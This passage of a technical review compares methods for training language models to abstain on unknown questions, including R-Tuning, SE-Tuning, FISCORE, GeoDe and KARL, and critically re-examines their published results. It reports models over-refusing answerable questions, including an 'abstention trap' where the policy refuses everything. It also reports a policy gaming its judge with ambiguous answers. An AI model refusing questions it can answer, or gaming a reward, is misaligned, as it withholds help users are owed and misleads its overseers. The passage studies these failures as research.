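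The FAITH experiments also don't remove confidence and entropy separately, so they can't show how much each signal contributes. A version with only the labels "has knowledge" and "no knowledge" would show whether the honesty label helps.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) gives little support to the idea that models handle numbers badly. Its models were fine-tuned to express uncertainty in their answers, either in words or as numbers. The numerical version scored slightly higher on how well the stated uncertainty matched the model's own, possibly because numbers are easier to score. Writing a number is a different task from using one in a prompt, but the result shows that fine-tuning can give numbers a usable meaning.

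When Amatya and colleagues reproduced FAITH, adding the state to the prompt didn't help on unfamiliar benchmarks. Their model answered 4.9% of SimpleQA questions correctly with the state and 5.8% without it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it scored 17.0% with the state and 19.3% without.

### Gains from PPO

With Llama-3-8B, PPO raised FAITH's average in-domain Precision by 1.5 points and UAlign's by 0.5. (Dong and colleagues put UAlign's gain at 0.7 in their text, but it is 0.5 in their table.) Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to FAITH's reward, but with Mistral-7B, PPO raised FAITH's Precision by only 0.6 points and UAlign's by 4.2.

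Neither comparison isolates the effect of the reward, because the two systems have different prompts and the in-domain scores for UAlign with and without PPO come from different papers. Since the added term should cancel, the difference for Llama-3-8B more likely comes from something else, such as the reward model's use of the state when it judges an answer. Training FAITH with the same prompts but a reward of 1 or 0 would show how much the choice of reward matters.

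The independent reproduction found a smaller gain. PPO raised Precision by an average of 0.33 points across the three in-domain datasets and WebQuestions, compared with 1.20 in the published results, and Precision fell by 0.6 on TriviaQA. Amatya and colleagues used only about 10,000 of the 94,000 training prompts, so a longer run might have done better. But the average reward rose only from −0.37 near the start to −0.34 at the end. A change that small could come from the mix of questions alone, because the added term differs by up to four points between questions.

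### Exceptions with Mistral

FAITH doesn't win every comparison when Mistral-7B is the base model. On NQ-Open, its Precision is 48.1%, below UAlign's 54.2% and the 54.5% that the original model reaches when prompted to reason first. But FAITH's Truthfulness is 23.9%, higher than UAlign's 19.6%. Assuming neither system refused any questions, about 50% of the questions counted as known for FAITH and 36% for UAlign. A larger set of known questions probably includes harder ones, which would lower Precision even if FAITH's answers were no worse.

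Different labels may also explain the odd results on WebQuestions, where PPO seems to raise Precision by 3.5 points but lower Truthfulness by 3.1. By the same calculation, 80% of the questions counted as known for the SFT version and 70% for the PPO version, so we can't tell from these scores whether PPO improved the answers.

The small average benefit of sampled states over predicted ones comes mostly from one model on one dataset. Precision rises by 2.9 points for Llama-3-8B on SciQ. In the other in-domain comparisons it rises by about a point or less, except for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, where it falls by 0.9 points.

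### The retrieval step

After the policy answers, a search program finds the three Wikipedia passages closest in meaning to the question. Another fine-tuned model, called the rectifier, reads the question, the state, the policy's answer and the passages, then writes the final answer. During training, the rectifier reads one of the six sampled answers, chosen at random, instead of the policy's answer, so it learns from both right and wrong answers.

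One example question is what ecological role protists play at the other end of food webs from producers. The policy answered "consumers". One of the passages said that food chains end with decay and decomposers, and the rectifier correctly changed the answer to "decomposers".

For Llama-3-8B, retrieval raised average in-domain Precision by 0.6 points and Truthfulness by 0.7. The Truthfulness gain is visible in the results for individual datasets, although the published averages suggest almost none. For Mistral-7B, average Precision fell by 0.2 points because it dropped by 2.3 on SciQ, though it rose by 2.6 on WebQuestions.

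Dong and colleagues also counted how often the rectifier turned wrong answers into right ones and vice versa. These changes were improvements 87% of the time on TriviaQA, 68% on NQ-Open, 63% on WebQuestions and only 40% on SciQ. They call harmful changes rare, which may be true as a share of all answers, but on SciQ harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones.

The gains from retrieval are small partly because of the scoring. Retrieval is most useful for facts that the model lacks, but neither Precision nor Truthfulness counts correct answers to unknown questions. Ordinary accuracy would be a better test. Adding the same retrieval step to other methods also helped, raising Llama-3-8B's in-domain Precision by 1.0 point with ordinary SFT and by 0.5 points with UAlign.

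### FAITH and refusal

The published scores imply that FAITH's models rarely or never refuse unknown questions. On SciQ, the PPO version of Mistral-7B has a Precision of 83.68% and a Truthfulness of 51.8%. Both scores match exactly if 619 of the 1,000 questions are known and the model answers 518 of those correctly and refuses none of the unknown ones. The SFT version's scores match if the same 619 questions are known and the model gives 513 correct answers and no refusals.

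The results for the PPO version of Llama-3-8B are also consistent with 619 known questions. This may be a coincidence, or Dong and colleagues may have used one set of labels for both models. If they used one set, "known" wouldn't describe what each model knows.

This training can undo a model's existing tendency to refuse questions. Amatya and colleagues applied FAITH to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which originally refused 81.2% of SimpleQA questions, answered 3.4% correctly and answered 15.4% incorrectly. Afterwards it refused none and answered 95.1% incorrectly. SFT alone had already reduced refusals to 0.1%, so PPO wasn't the cause. The short reference answers also shortened the model's biographies, from an average of 274 words to three.

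## Entropy over all answers or confidence in each answer: R-Tuning, SE-Tuning and FISCORE

UAlign and FAITH give the model its measured confidence and entropy as input, but their published scores show little sign that either method teaches refusal. Simpler methods use the measurement only once, to decide which training questions the model should learn to refuse. Models trained this way do refuse, often too much. FISCORE, a reinforcement learning method from October 2025, also teaches refusal, but it gives each sampled answer its own confidence instead of computing one entropy value for the whole question.

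### Relabeling the questions a model gets wrong

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) asks the model each training question once and compares its answer with the reference. It then trains the model on the reference answer, followed by a question about whether it is sure and the reply "I am sure" if the model's own answer was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. The model therefore still learns the correct answers to the questions it got wrong.

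A variant called R-Tuning-R replaces the reference answer with a refusal, such as "It is impossible to know", whenever the model was wrong. Later papers, including those on UAlign and FISCORE, use the name R-Tuning for versions that do this.

ParaRel is a set of short factual questions, such as which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of. LLaMA-7B originally answered 37.8% of the in-domain test questions correctly. After R-Tuning-R, it answered only 44.1% of the questions but got 86.0% of those right. The original model got 72.2% of those same questions right, so most of the improvement in accuracy came from choosing which questions to answer, and the rest came from answering them better.

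A model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on all the reference answers, with no refusals, answered 63.7% of the test questions correctly and 36.3% incorrectly. The R-Tuning-R model answered about 38% correctly and 6% incorrectly. It avoided most of the errors, but it also withheld many answers that ordinary fine-tuning would have taught it. On ParaRel topics outside the training data, it answered about 20% of all questions correctly, down from 34.4% before training.

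### Relabeling by entropy

R-Tuning-U, another variant, chooses the "unsure" questions without checking the model's answers against reference answers. The model answers each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and Zhang, Diao and colleagues calculate the entropy of the answers, counting different wordings as different answers. However much the model knows, the half of the questions with the highest entropy get "I am unsure" and the other half get "I am sure". The training text still contains the reference answers.

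To compare the two signals, Zhang, Diao and colleagues rank a model's answers by its certainty and average the accuracy above each possible cutoff to get a score. R-Tuning-U beat R-Tuning in all six comparisons on ParaRel but in only two of six on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. With LLaMA-13B, switching from R-Tuning to R-Tuning-U raised the score on unfamiliar ParaRel topics from 77.3 to 80.9 but lowered it on unfamiliar MMLU topics from 77.4 to 72.7.

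In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) group the answers by meaning instead. Later papers call their method SE-Tuning. The model writes one standard answer at a temperature of 0.1 and ten more at 1.0. If the semantic entropy of the ten is above a threshold, the desired response is "I don't know the answer." Otherwise, it is the standard answer, whether right or wrong.

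The next table applies this rule to the earlier sets of ten answers, using a threshold of 1 nat and treating the most common answer in each set as the standard answer. The last column shows the desired response if the label depends on whether the standard answer is correct.

| Set | Entropy | Entropy label | Correctness label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ten correct | 0 | Standard answer (right) | Standard answer (right) |
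| B: ten with the same wrong answer | 0 | Standard answer (wrong) | Refusal |
| C: four correct, six with the same wrong answer | 0.67 | Standard answer (wrong) | Refusal |
| D: four correct, six different wrong answers | 1.75 | Refusal | Standard answer (right) |

Entropy labels teach the model to repeat its errors in sets B and C and to withhold a correct answer in set D. Cases like set B are self-consistent errors, which semantic entropy rarely detects. They are a serious problem for questions that invite common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA.

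Entropy can also be high when all of a model's answers are correct. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) points out that some questions have many adequate answers with different meanings. A model asked to name a French river could give ten different correct answers, and SE-Tuning would teach it to refuse the question.

### Entropy labels against correctness labels

Despite these problems, entropy labels did better than correctness labels in SE-Tuning's own experiments. Tjandra and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,000 questions per dataset and used the same desired responses for both signals, so only the choice of questions to refuse differed. They measured the result with the accuracy-engagement distance (AED), for which lower is better:

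AED = √[(I² + (N − C)²) / (2N²)]

Here N is the number of questions, C the number of correct answers and I the number of wrong ones. A model that answers everything has an AED of one minus its accuracy, and a model that refuses everything has an AED of 0.71. If a model currently answers everything, refusing a question improves its AED when its chance of answering correctly was below 50%. This break-even chance falls as the model refuses more, because I shrinks and N − C grows.

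| Test | SE-Tuning, Llama-3-70B grouping | SE-Tuning, DeBERTa grouping | Correctness labels | R-Tuning-U | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, in-domain | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.467 |
| Short answers, out-of-domain | 0.473 | 0.482 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.525 |
| Full sentences, in-domain | 0.364 | 0.411 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.380 |
| Full sentences, out-of-domain | 0.406 | 0.432 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.425 |

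Training with correctness labels improved on the original model in only one of the four rows. For full sentences, SE-Tuning beat the original model only when Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model than the one being trained, grouped the answers. R-Tuning-U did badly on sentences because two sentences with the same meaning rarely have exactly the same wording.

The comparison gives entropy one advantage. For each entropy method, Tjandra and colleagues trained models with nine thresholds, kept the one with the lowest AED on 500 validation questions, and reported in-domain results on those same questions. Correctness labels had no threshold to adjust. Entropy still does better on the out-of-domain questions, which weren't used to choose the threshold, though by only 0.035 for short answers. Choosing the threshold also requires reference answers, so SE-Tuning isn't entirely free of them.

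Some of the difference comes from unstable training. On TriviaQA with short answers, correctness labels gave an average AED of 0.315 with a standard deviation of 0.059 over three runs, while SE-Tuning gave 0.251 with a standard deviation of 0.002. The original model scored 0.250, so on this dataset SE-Tuning barely changed the score, while correctness labels made it worse. A correctness label can depend on one lucky guess, and Tjandra and colleagues suggest that entropy is easier to learn from because it describes the model's own uncertainty.

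### Rewarding "sure" and "unsure" answer by answer

FISCORE doesn't relabel questions. The model writes an answer followed by "sure" or "unsure", and An and Xu treat "unsure" as a refusal. During GRPO training, the current policy writes ten such responses to each question, and a program groups the answers by meaning. The confidence reward for each response is

1 if its group has at least five members and it says "sure",
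1 if its group has fewer than five members and it says "unsure",
0 otherwise.

A correct answer also earns an accuracy reward of 1, and a properly formatted response earns a format reward of 1. The total is

confidence reward + 4 × accuracy reward + 2 × format reward,

and the first two terms count only if the format is right. For sets C and D, this gives the following rewards, leaving out the two points for format:

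| Answer | Group size | Reward if "sure" | Reward if "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set C, correct | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Set C, wrong | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Set D, correct | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Set D, wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In set C, the confidence reward pushes the policy to be sure of the wrong answer and unsure of the right one. The accuracy reward is the same whether the response includes the word "sure" or "unsure", so it corrects this only indirectly, by making the wrong answer less common.

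Suppose half of the responses with each answer in set C say "sure". The mean reward is then 2.1 and the standard deviation is about 2.02. A correct answer has an advantage of +0.94 with "sure" and +1.43 with "unsure". The wrong answer has an advantage of −0.54 with "sure" and −1.04 with "unsure". GRPO therefore makes both kinds of correct response more likely and both kinds of wrong response less likely. Without the accuracy reward, the wrong answer with "sure" would have an advantage of +1, and a correct answer with "sure" would have an advantage of −1.

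The confidence reward also changes as correct answers become more common. With five correct answers and five identical wrong ones, it favors "sure" for both. With six correct and four wrong, it favors "sure" for the right answer and "unsure" for the wrong one. In set D, one more correct answer is enough to produce this result.

An and Xu also remove every question with an entropy below 1 before training. They argue that such questions would make the model abstain too rarely and give GRPO little to learn from. This filter excludes sets A, B and C but keeps set D. A question could still come to resemble set C as the policy's answers change during training.

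So FISCORE initially handles sets C and D no better than an entropy threshold does. Its advantage is clearer when most of the answers agree on the right one, since entropy is a single number for the whole question and can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. An and Xu give the example of a question about which mythical beings supposedly lived on the slopes of Mount Etna. In ten samples, FISCORE's model answered "Cyclops" seven times and "Centaurs" three times, and it was sure only of "Cyclops". A model that used the same algorithm with entropy was sure of all ten answers.

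This difference matters less in normal use, when the model writes only one answer at a temperature of zero. That answer usually belongs to the largest group, so its confidence depends mostly on the question. FISCORE also has to write an answer even when it then rejects it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct took 35 seconds to respond to 100 TriviaQA questions with FISCORE and 12 seconds with ordinary prompting.

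### Scoring answers and refusals together

An and Xu call a question known if the original model's single answer to it was correct, and unknown otherwise. This is stricter than UAlign's rule of one correct answer in ten. They count five outcomes:

- N₁: known and correct
- N₂: known and incorrect
- N₃: known and refused
- N₄: unknown and incorrect
- N₅: unknown and refused

From these they calculate two F1 scores, each of which is the harmonic mean of a precision and a recall:

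F1 for answering = 2N₁ / (2N₁ + 2N₂ + N₃ + N₄)

F1 for abstaining = 2N₅ / (2N₅ + N₃ + N₄)

The overall reliability score is the harmonic mean of the F1 scores for answering and abstaining. The invented model from earlier that sometimes refuses has N₁ = 42, N₂ = 6, N₃ = 12, N₄ = 9 and N₅ = 30. Its F1 is 71.8% for answering and 74.1% for abstaining, so its reliability is 72.9%. The model that always answers has a reliability of zero, because it never refuses an unknown question. Reliability therefore shows when a model has not learned to refuse, which UAlign's Precision and Truthfulness do not.

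The reliability score, however, has no outcome for an unknown question that the trained model answers correctly. FISCORE raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on ParaRel from 48.8% to 59.4%, so at least 10.6% of the questions must have gone from wrong to right. The published F1 scores roughly fit the assumption that An and Xu left these answers out, in which case the reliability score gives FISCORE no credit for them.

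### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

The next table shows reliability in percent. All the training methods used ParaRel as training data, so the other three datasets are out-of-domain. The prompting baseline is the original model, prompted to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to its answer. GRPO-SE, another baseline, combines GRPO with semantic entropy.

| Model and method | ParaRel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
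|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompting | 69.3 | 55.0 | 25.9 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, R-Tuning-U | 75.2 | 47.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SE-Tuning | 76.6 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 31.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GRPO-SE | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, FISCORE | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompting | 80.2 | 59.9 | 39.9 | 49.2 |
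| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, R-Tuning | 82.7 | 54.4 | 38.7 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, R-Tuning-U | 70.1 | 51.0 | 46.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SE-Tuning | 76.5 | 45.4 | 47.2 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO-SE | 79.0 | 72.0 | 55.3 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, FISCORE | 76.6 | 81.1 | 66.8 | 64.6 |

FISCORE has the highest score on every unfamiliar dataset. On ParaRel, R-Tuning is best for both models, and with Qwen, even prompting beats FISCORE by 3.6 points. FISCORE is weak at refusing there. With Llama, its F1 for abstaining is 67.1%, compared with 79.6% for R-Tuning. The missing outcome accounts for part of R-Tuning's lead. If we count all correct answers plus refusals of unknown questions, the published scores imply a total of roughly 80% for both methods with Llama. With Qwen, they imply about 84% for R-Tuning and 80% for FISCORE.

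The methods that relabel training data refused far too often on unfamiliar questions. R-Tuning's Llama model answered 26.3% of TriviaQA questions correctly, down from 68.4% before training, while FISCORE's answered 61.7% correctly.

### Training without the accuracy reward

The accuracy reward is meant to stop the policy from becoming confident in one repeated wrong answer. When An and Xu removed it, Qwen instead abstained on almost every TriviaQA question, with a high F1 for abstaining and an F1 near zero for answering.

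The choice of training questions helps explain why. If seven of ten answers agree, the entropy is at most 0.94, so the filter removes the question (assuming that An and Xu also used ten samples for the filter). Each remaining question starts with at most six answers for which "sure" is right, and many start with none. The policy can therefore earn most of the confidence reward by always saying "unsure". If its answers also become more varied, it earns the full reward every time, and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

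Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, prove a related limit for a different reward, which by itself organizes the answers into a pattern that reveals errors without making correct answers more frequent. A correct answer gets the share of the other sampled answers that agree with it, and a wrong answer gets the share that disagree. Unlike FISCORE, this never rewards a wrong answer for being common. But in set C each wrong answer still gets more (4/9, or 0.44) than each correct one (3/9, or 0.33), and in set D the wrong answers get 1.

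Yu and colleagues therefore add a reward for correctness, as An and Xu do. For their Llama model, training with the combined reward raised the AUROC of a confidence score calculated from semantic entropy from 0.75 to 0.83, averaged over four datasets. Training on correctness alone raised it to 0.77. But accuracy on HotpotQA, the training dataset, was lower with the combined reward (27.0%) than with correctness alone (30.8%).

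### Does the comparison with GRPO-SE isolate the signal?

An and Xu present FISCORE's lead over GRPO-SE as evidence that confidence in each answer is a better signal than entropy over all of them. With Llama, the lead is 5.8 points on TriviaQA and 11.8 on Natural Questions. But they never write out GRPO-SE's reward. In their appendix, they say only that GRPO-SE uses the same processed data as SE-Tuning and the standard GRPO objective, which works with any reward.

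If GRPO-SE has no reward for correct answers, it differs from FISCORE in much more than the signal, because FISCORE gives accuracy four times the weight of confidence. The training questions may differ too. SE-Tuning needs low-entropy questions as examples of what to answer, while FISCORE removes questions with an entropy below 1.

With Llama, FISCORE's lead over GRPO-SE appears to come mostly from better or more frequent answers. On the three unfamiliar datasets, its F1 for answering is 10 to 16 points higher, while its F1 for abstaining differs by only +1.8, −1.4 and +2.1 points. With Qwen, the same pattern appears only on Natural Questions. On TriviaQA, FISCORE gains 11.7 points for answering but also 6.7 for abstaining, and on SciQ it gains more for abstaining (3.8 points) than for answering (2.5).

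F1 scores can't fully separate these effects, because a model that refuses fewer known questions also gets a higher F1 for answering. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, propose a cleaner test. They compare methods that answer the same share of questions and split the remaining errors exactly:

errors after = errors before − net answers corrected − wrong answers withheld

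Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and training leads it to refuse 30. If 24 of those refusals replace wrong answers and training also corrects a net 5 of the other answers, 11 errors remain among 70 answers, an error rate of 15.7%. Another method that made the same 30 refusals but corrected no answers would have an error rate of 22.9%, although it was just as good at deciding when to refuse.

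Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for an error, with the untrained model plus a simple filter that withheld answers to questions with high semantic entropy. Across nine combinations of models and datasets, 84.3% of TruthRL's refusals were on questions the untrained model had got wrong, compared with 84.6% of the filter's refusals. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers.

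They then trained models only for accuracy and afterwards added a filter that used a probe of the model's activations to measure confidence. At the same share of questions answered, the average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's. Zhang, Wang and colleagues didn't include FISCORE, but their results make it plausible that its accuracy reward accounts for much of its performance. A fair test would be to train GRPO-SE with FISCORE's accuracy reward and training questions and compare the two at the same refusal rate, but An and Xu don't report one.

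### Relabeling from internal activations

In April 2026, An, Lou and colleagues returned to relabeling in *Purging the Gray Zone*, with a method called GeoDe. They argue that correctness labels are unreliable for borderline questions, where a lucky guess or a formatting error can decide the label.

GeoDe first has the model answer 10,000 TriviaQA questions and trains a linear probe to predict from its activations which answers are correct. The probe amounts to a flat boundary between known and unknown questions. For each remaining training question, GeoDe calculates

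distance = (w · x + b) / ‖w‖,

where x is the list of activations, and w and b are the probe's learned weights and offset. A positive distance means that the probe predicts a correct answer. GeoDe keeps the 25% of questions farthest from the boundary on either side. It trains the model to give the reference answer to those on the known side and to say "I don't know" to those on the unknown side.

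With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and activations taken just before the answer, GeoDe's reliability was 77.1% on TriviaQA and 64.0% on Natural Questions, compared with 74.4% and 58.7% for R-Tuning. With Qwen3-8B, training on the quarter of questions farthest from the boundary gave 77.6% reliability on TriviaQA, compared with 74.6% for a middle quarter and 73.2% for the nearest quarter, so questions farther from the boundary were more useful for training.

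Sampling can achieve part of the same gain. An and colleagues also tested R-Tuning-01, which keeps only questions whose ten sampled answers are all correct or all wrong. With Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, it scored 76.2%, between R-Tuning's 75.0% and GeoDe's 77.6%. It also beat the version of GeoDe that reads activations after the answer, which scored 75.6%. R-Tuning-01 and GeoDe both discard borderline questions, including many of the "weakly known" facts that UAlign is meant to recover.

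The GeoDe experiments also suggest that ParaRel, rather than relabeling itself, caused many of R-Tuning's failures in the FISCORE comparison. After training on ParaRel, R-Tuning's reliability was only 43.5% on Natural Questions and 39.5% on SciQ, while FISCORE reached 61.3% and 62.3%. When An and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with R-Tuning on TriviaQA instead, its reliability was 58.7% and 63.5%, close to FISCORE's. The two papers check answers differently, one by string matching and the other with a language model as judge, so small differences between their results mean little. But the scoring method is unlikely to explain R-Tuning's differences of 15 and 24 points.

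## Measuring the boundary during training: KARL

Training changes what a model can answer, but the relabeling methods decide before training which questions it should refuse, and UAlign's predictors stay fixed. KARL, which Gao and colleagues released in April 2026, remeasures the boundary whenever a question comes up in training, using the group of answers GRPO already samples.

### Labels that go out of date

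In the right-or-wrong training described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 38.7% to 56.3%. Refusal labels assigned before training would now be wrong for some of the newly answered questions, and would teach the model to withhold answers it had just learned to give. Only some would be affected because these accuracies count just the model's answer at temperature zero. Many of the questions it missed at first would have had a correct answer among eight or ten samples, so they already counted as known.

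Taking more samples before training makes the labels more precise, but they still describe the model as it was before training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) sampled 256 answers per question for its R-Tuning baseline and for one variant of its own method. With that many samples, even a question the model gets right 1% of the time counts as known 92% of the time. KARL's measurement is much less precise because it uses only eight answers, but it is always current and needs no extra sampling.

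### The reward rule

The eight answers come from the current policy at a temperature of 1.0. A program first searches them for phrases such as "I don't know". Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger model, then judges whether the remaining answers are correct. The reward for each answer depends on the whole group:

| Group | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one correct answer | +1 | −1 | −1 |
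| No correct answer | (none) | −1 | +1 |

The separate search for refusals closes a loophole. When the judge model sorted answers into all three categories by itself, the policy learned to write ambiguous responses that could pass as correct if they contained the right answer and as refusals if they didn't.

In set B from the earlier examples (the same wrong answer ten times), every answer gets a reward of −1, so all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing. The policy should refuse this question, but GRPO can't reinforce a refusal that wasn't sampled. If one of the ten answers were a refusal, its advantage would be +3 and each wrong answer's would be −0.33.

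Sets C and D each contain four correct answers, so KARL treats them identically. It doesn't use entropy, so whether the wrong answers agree with each other makes no difference.

The advantages are +1.22 for a correct answer and −0.82 for a wrong one. These are the same as with right-or-wrong rewards, because GRPO's scaling removes the difference between rewards of +1 and −1 and rewards of 1 and 0. KARL's rule therefore differs from right-or-wrong scoring only in groups with no correct answer.

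### The abstention trap

TruthRL's rewards (+1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal, −1 for an error) are the same for every group. Suppose a group contains six wrong answers and two refusals. The mean reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each refusal has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. A refusal reward of −0.9 or +0.5 would give the same advantages. As long as a refusal scores higher than an error, a group like this pushes the policy towards refusing with the same strength, however small the difference in reward.

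The next table compares the two rules on this group and on one with a correct answer, five wrong answers and two refusals.

| Group and answer | Advantage, fixed reward | Advantage, KARL |
|---|---|---|
| No correct answer: refusal | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| No correct answer: wrong | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| One correct answer: correct | +2.12 | +2.65 |
| One correct answer: refusal | +0.71 | −0.38 |
| One correct answer: wrong | −0.71 | −0.38 |

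The fixed reward reinforces refusals even in the second group. By Wei and colleagues' formula, a refusal has a negative advantage only when correct answers outnumber wrong ones. This matches the reward rule, under which the one-point penalty for a wrong answer gives refusing a higher expected reward than answering whenever the chance of being correct is below 50%. Wei and colleagues, however, describe any group with both a refusal and a correct answer as discouraging refusal, and they saw refusals decline in such groups during training.

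The policy can end up refusing the easy questions too. Gao and colleagues sampled groups of eight responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training. Among the groups that could influence refusal, the most common were those with only wrong answers and refusals, so early training mostly teaches the policy to refuse. In their runs with the fixed reward, accuracy always fell early on. With the smallest batch size, 64, the policy soon refused every question, which made all its rewards equal, so it stopped learning.

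When no answer is correct, KARL's rule has the same effect on the model as the fixed reward, so it can't avoid the trap by itself. Gao and colleagues avoid it by changing the rewards partway through training.

### Two stages

In the first stage, half of the questions use right-or-wrong rewards and the other half use KARL's rule. The two differ only when a group has no correct answer, so this stage pushes the policy towards refusal half as often as KARL's rule alone would. The policy can improve its answers while still refusing often enough for GRPO to sample some refusals. The second stage uses KARL's rule for every question, to turn the remaining errors into refusals. Each stage takes half of the training steps, and the training set is a random sample of 19,200 questions from Natural Questions.

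### Results

Each cell in the next table gives the percentages of correct answers, refusals and wrong answers, in that order. Only Natural Questions is in-domain. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions.

| Model and dataset | Prompting | Fixed reward | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 |
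| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 71.6 / 1.3 / 27.1 | 61.4 / 32.3 / 6.3 | 67.9 / 23.5 / 8.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BioASQ | 55.8 / 0.3 / 43.9 | 39.0 / 57.0 / 4.0 | 57.7 / 32.8 / 9.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 81.7 / 0.3 / 18.0 | 71.9 / 18.1 / 10.0 | 80.0 / 9.1 / 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 49.7 / 17.0 / 33.3 | 39.2 / 52.2 / 8.6 | 51.7 / 30.9 / 17.4 |
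| Qwen2.5-7B, BioASQ | 43.2 / 21.8 / 35.0 | 25.2 / 67.8 / 7.0 | 43.0 / 35.2 / 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 88.0 / 0.9 / 11.1 | 83.6 / 8.2 / 8.2 | 87.2 / 2.3 / 10.5 |

KARL clearly trains models to refuse, but the published scores for UAlign and FAITH don't show whether those methods do. On Natural Questions, KARL cut Llama's wrong answers from 55.3% to 16.7% and still produced more correct answers than prompting. On unfamiliar datasets, KARL's accuracy stayed within four points of prompting for both models, whereas the fixed reward lowered accuracy by up to 18 points.

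KARL also makes more errors than the fixed reward in every row. Its Llama model gives 7.8 more correct answers and 5.2 more wrong ones per 100 questions on Natural Questions. The fixed reward is therefore better if one error does more harm than 1.5 correct answers do good, as a medical service might well judge.

Gao and colleagues rank the methods by a reliability score, a different one from An and Xu's. With T, U and F as the shares of correct answers, refusals and errors, it is

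(1 − U) × (1 − F) + U × T.

Because the three shares add up to one, this simplifies to T + U × (1 − U). The credit for refusing, U × (1 − U), is greatest when the model refuses half of the questions, whichever questions it refuses, and falls if it refuses more. On Natural Questions, Qwen trained with the fixed reward refuses 83.0% of the questions and gets only 14 points of credit for refusing. With Qwen on ARC-Challenge, the fixed reward scores 91.1 and KARL 89.4, although Gao and colleagues write that KARL has the highest score for every model and dataset.

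A simpler measure is correct answers minus errors, which is what TruthRL trains for. KARL scores higher in seven of the eight rows. The exception is Qwen on Natural Questions, where KARL scores 2.1 and the fixed reward scores 6.8.

The fixed reward did better in a test by its inventors, Wei and colleagues. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with TruthRL cut its wrong answers on Natural Questions from 49.2% to 30.9% and left correct answers almost unchanged, at 43.8%. The two papers report different accuracies for the model even before training, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the fixed reward doesn't inevitably cause the large loss of correct answers seen in the KARL experiments.

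### The contribution of each stage

The ablations separate KARL's reward rule from its schedule. These are the percentages for Llama on Natural Questions:

| Version | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| KARL's rule throughout | 36.0 | 50.0 | 14.0 |
| First stage only | 50.6 | 18.0 | 31.4 |
| Both stages (KARL) | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |
| Right-or-wrong rewards only in the first stage, then KARL's rule | 55.5 | 0.0 | 44.5 |

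On this dataset, KARL's rule did little better than the fixed reward when used throughout training, so most of the improvement came from the schedule. The rule made more difference on unfamiliar questions. On BioASQ, using it throughout training gave 52.7% correct answers, compared with 39.0% for the fixed reward.

The second stage removed 14.7 wrong answers per 100 questions but also 7.9 correct ones, so about a third of the added refusals replaced correct answers. Gao and colleagues claim that this stage doesn't sacrifice accuracy, but that is true only in comparison with the original model.

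In the last row, the first stage uses only right-or-wrong rewards. By the end of that stage the policy never refuses, so the second stage has no refusals to reward and can't bring them back. Training on easy questions causes a similar failure. When the original model already answered about 90% of the training questions correctly, the trained model refused only 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong.

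Some results don't fit this explanation well. Raising the share of right-or-wrong questions in the first stage from 50% to 75% should have reduced refusals, but they rose from 40.6% to 47.0%. Differences of a few points between versions may be due to chance.

Gao and colleagues don't report two comparisons that would have been more informative. Training with the fixed reward after the same first stage would show whether KARL's rule is needed. Keeping KARL's rule but labeling the questions before training would show how much updating the boundary helps. Without these comparisons, the case against old labels rests mostly on reasoning rather than experiments.

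### How low the bar is

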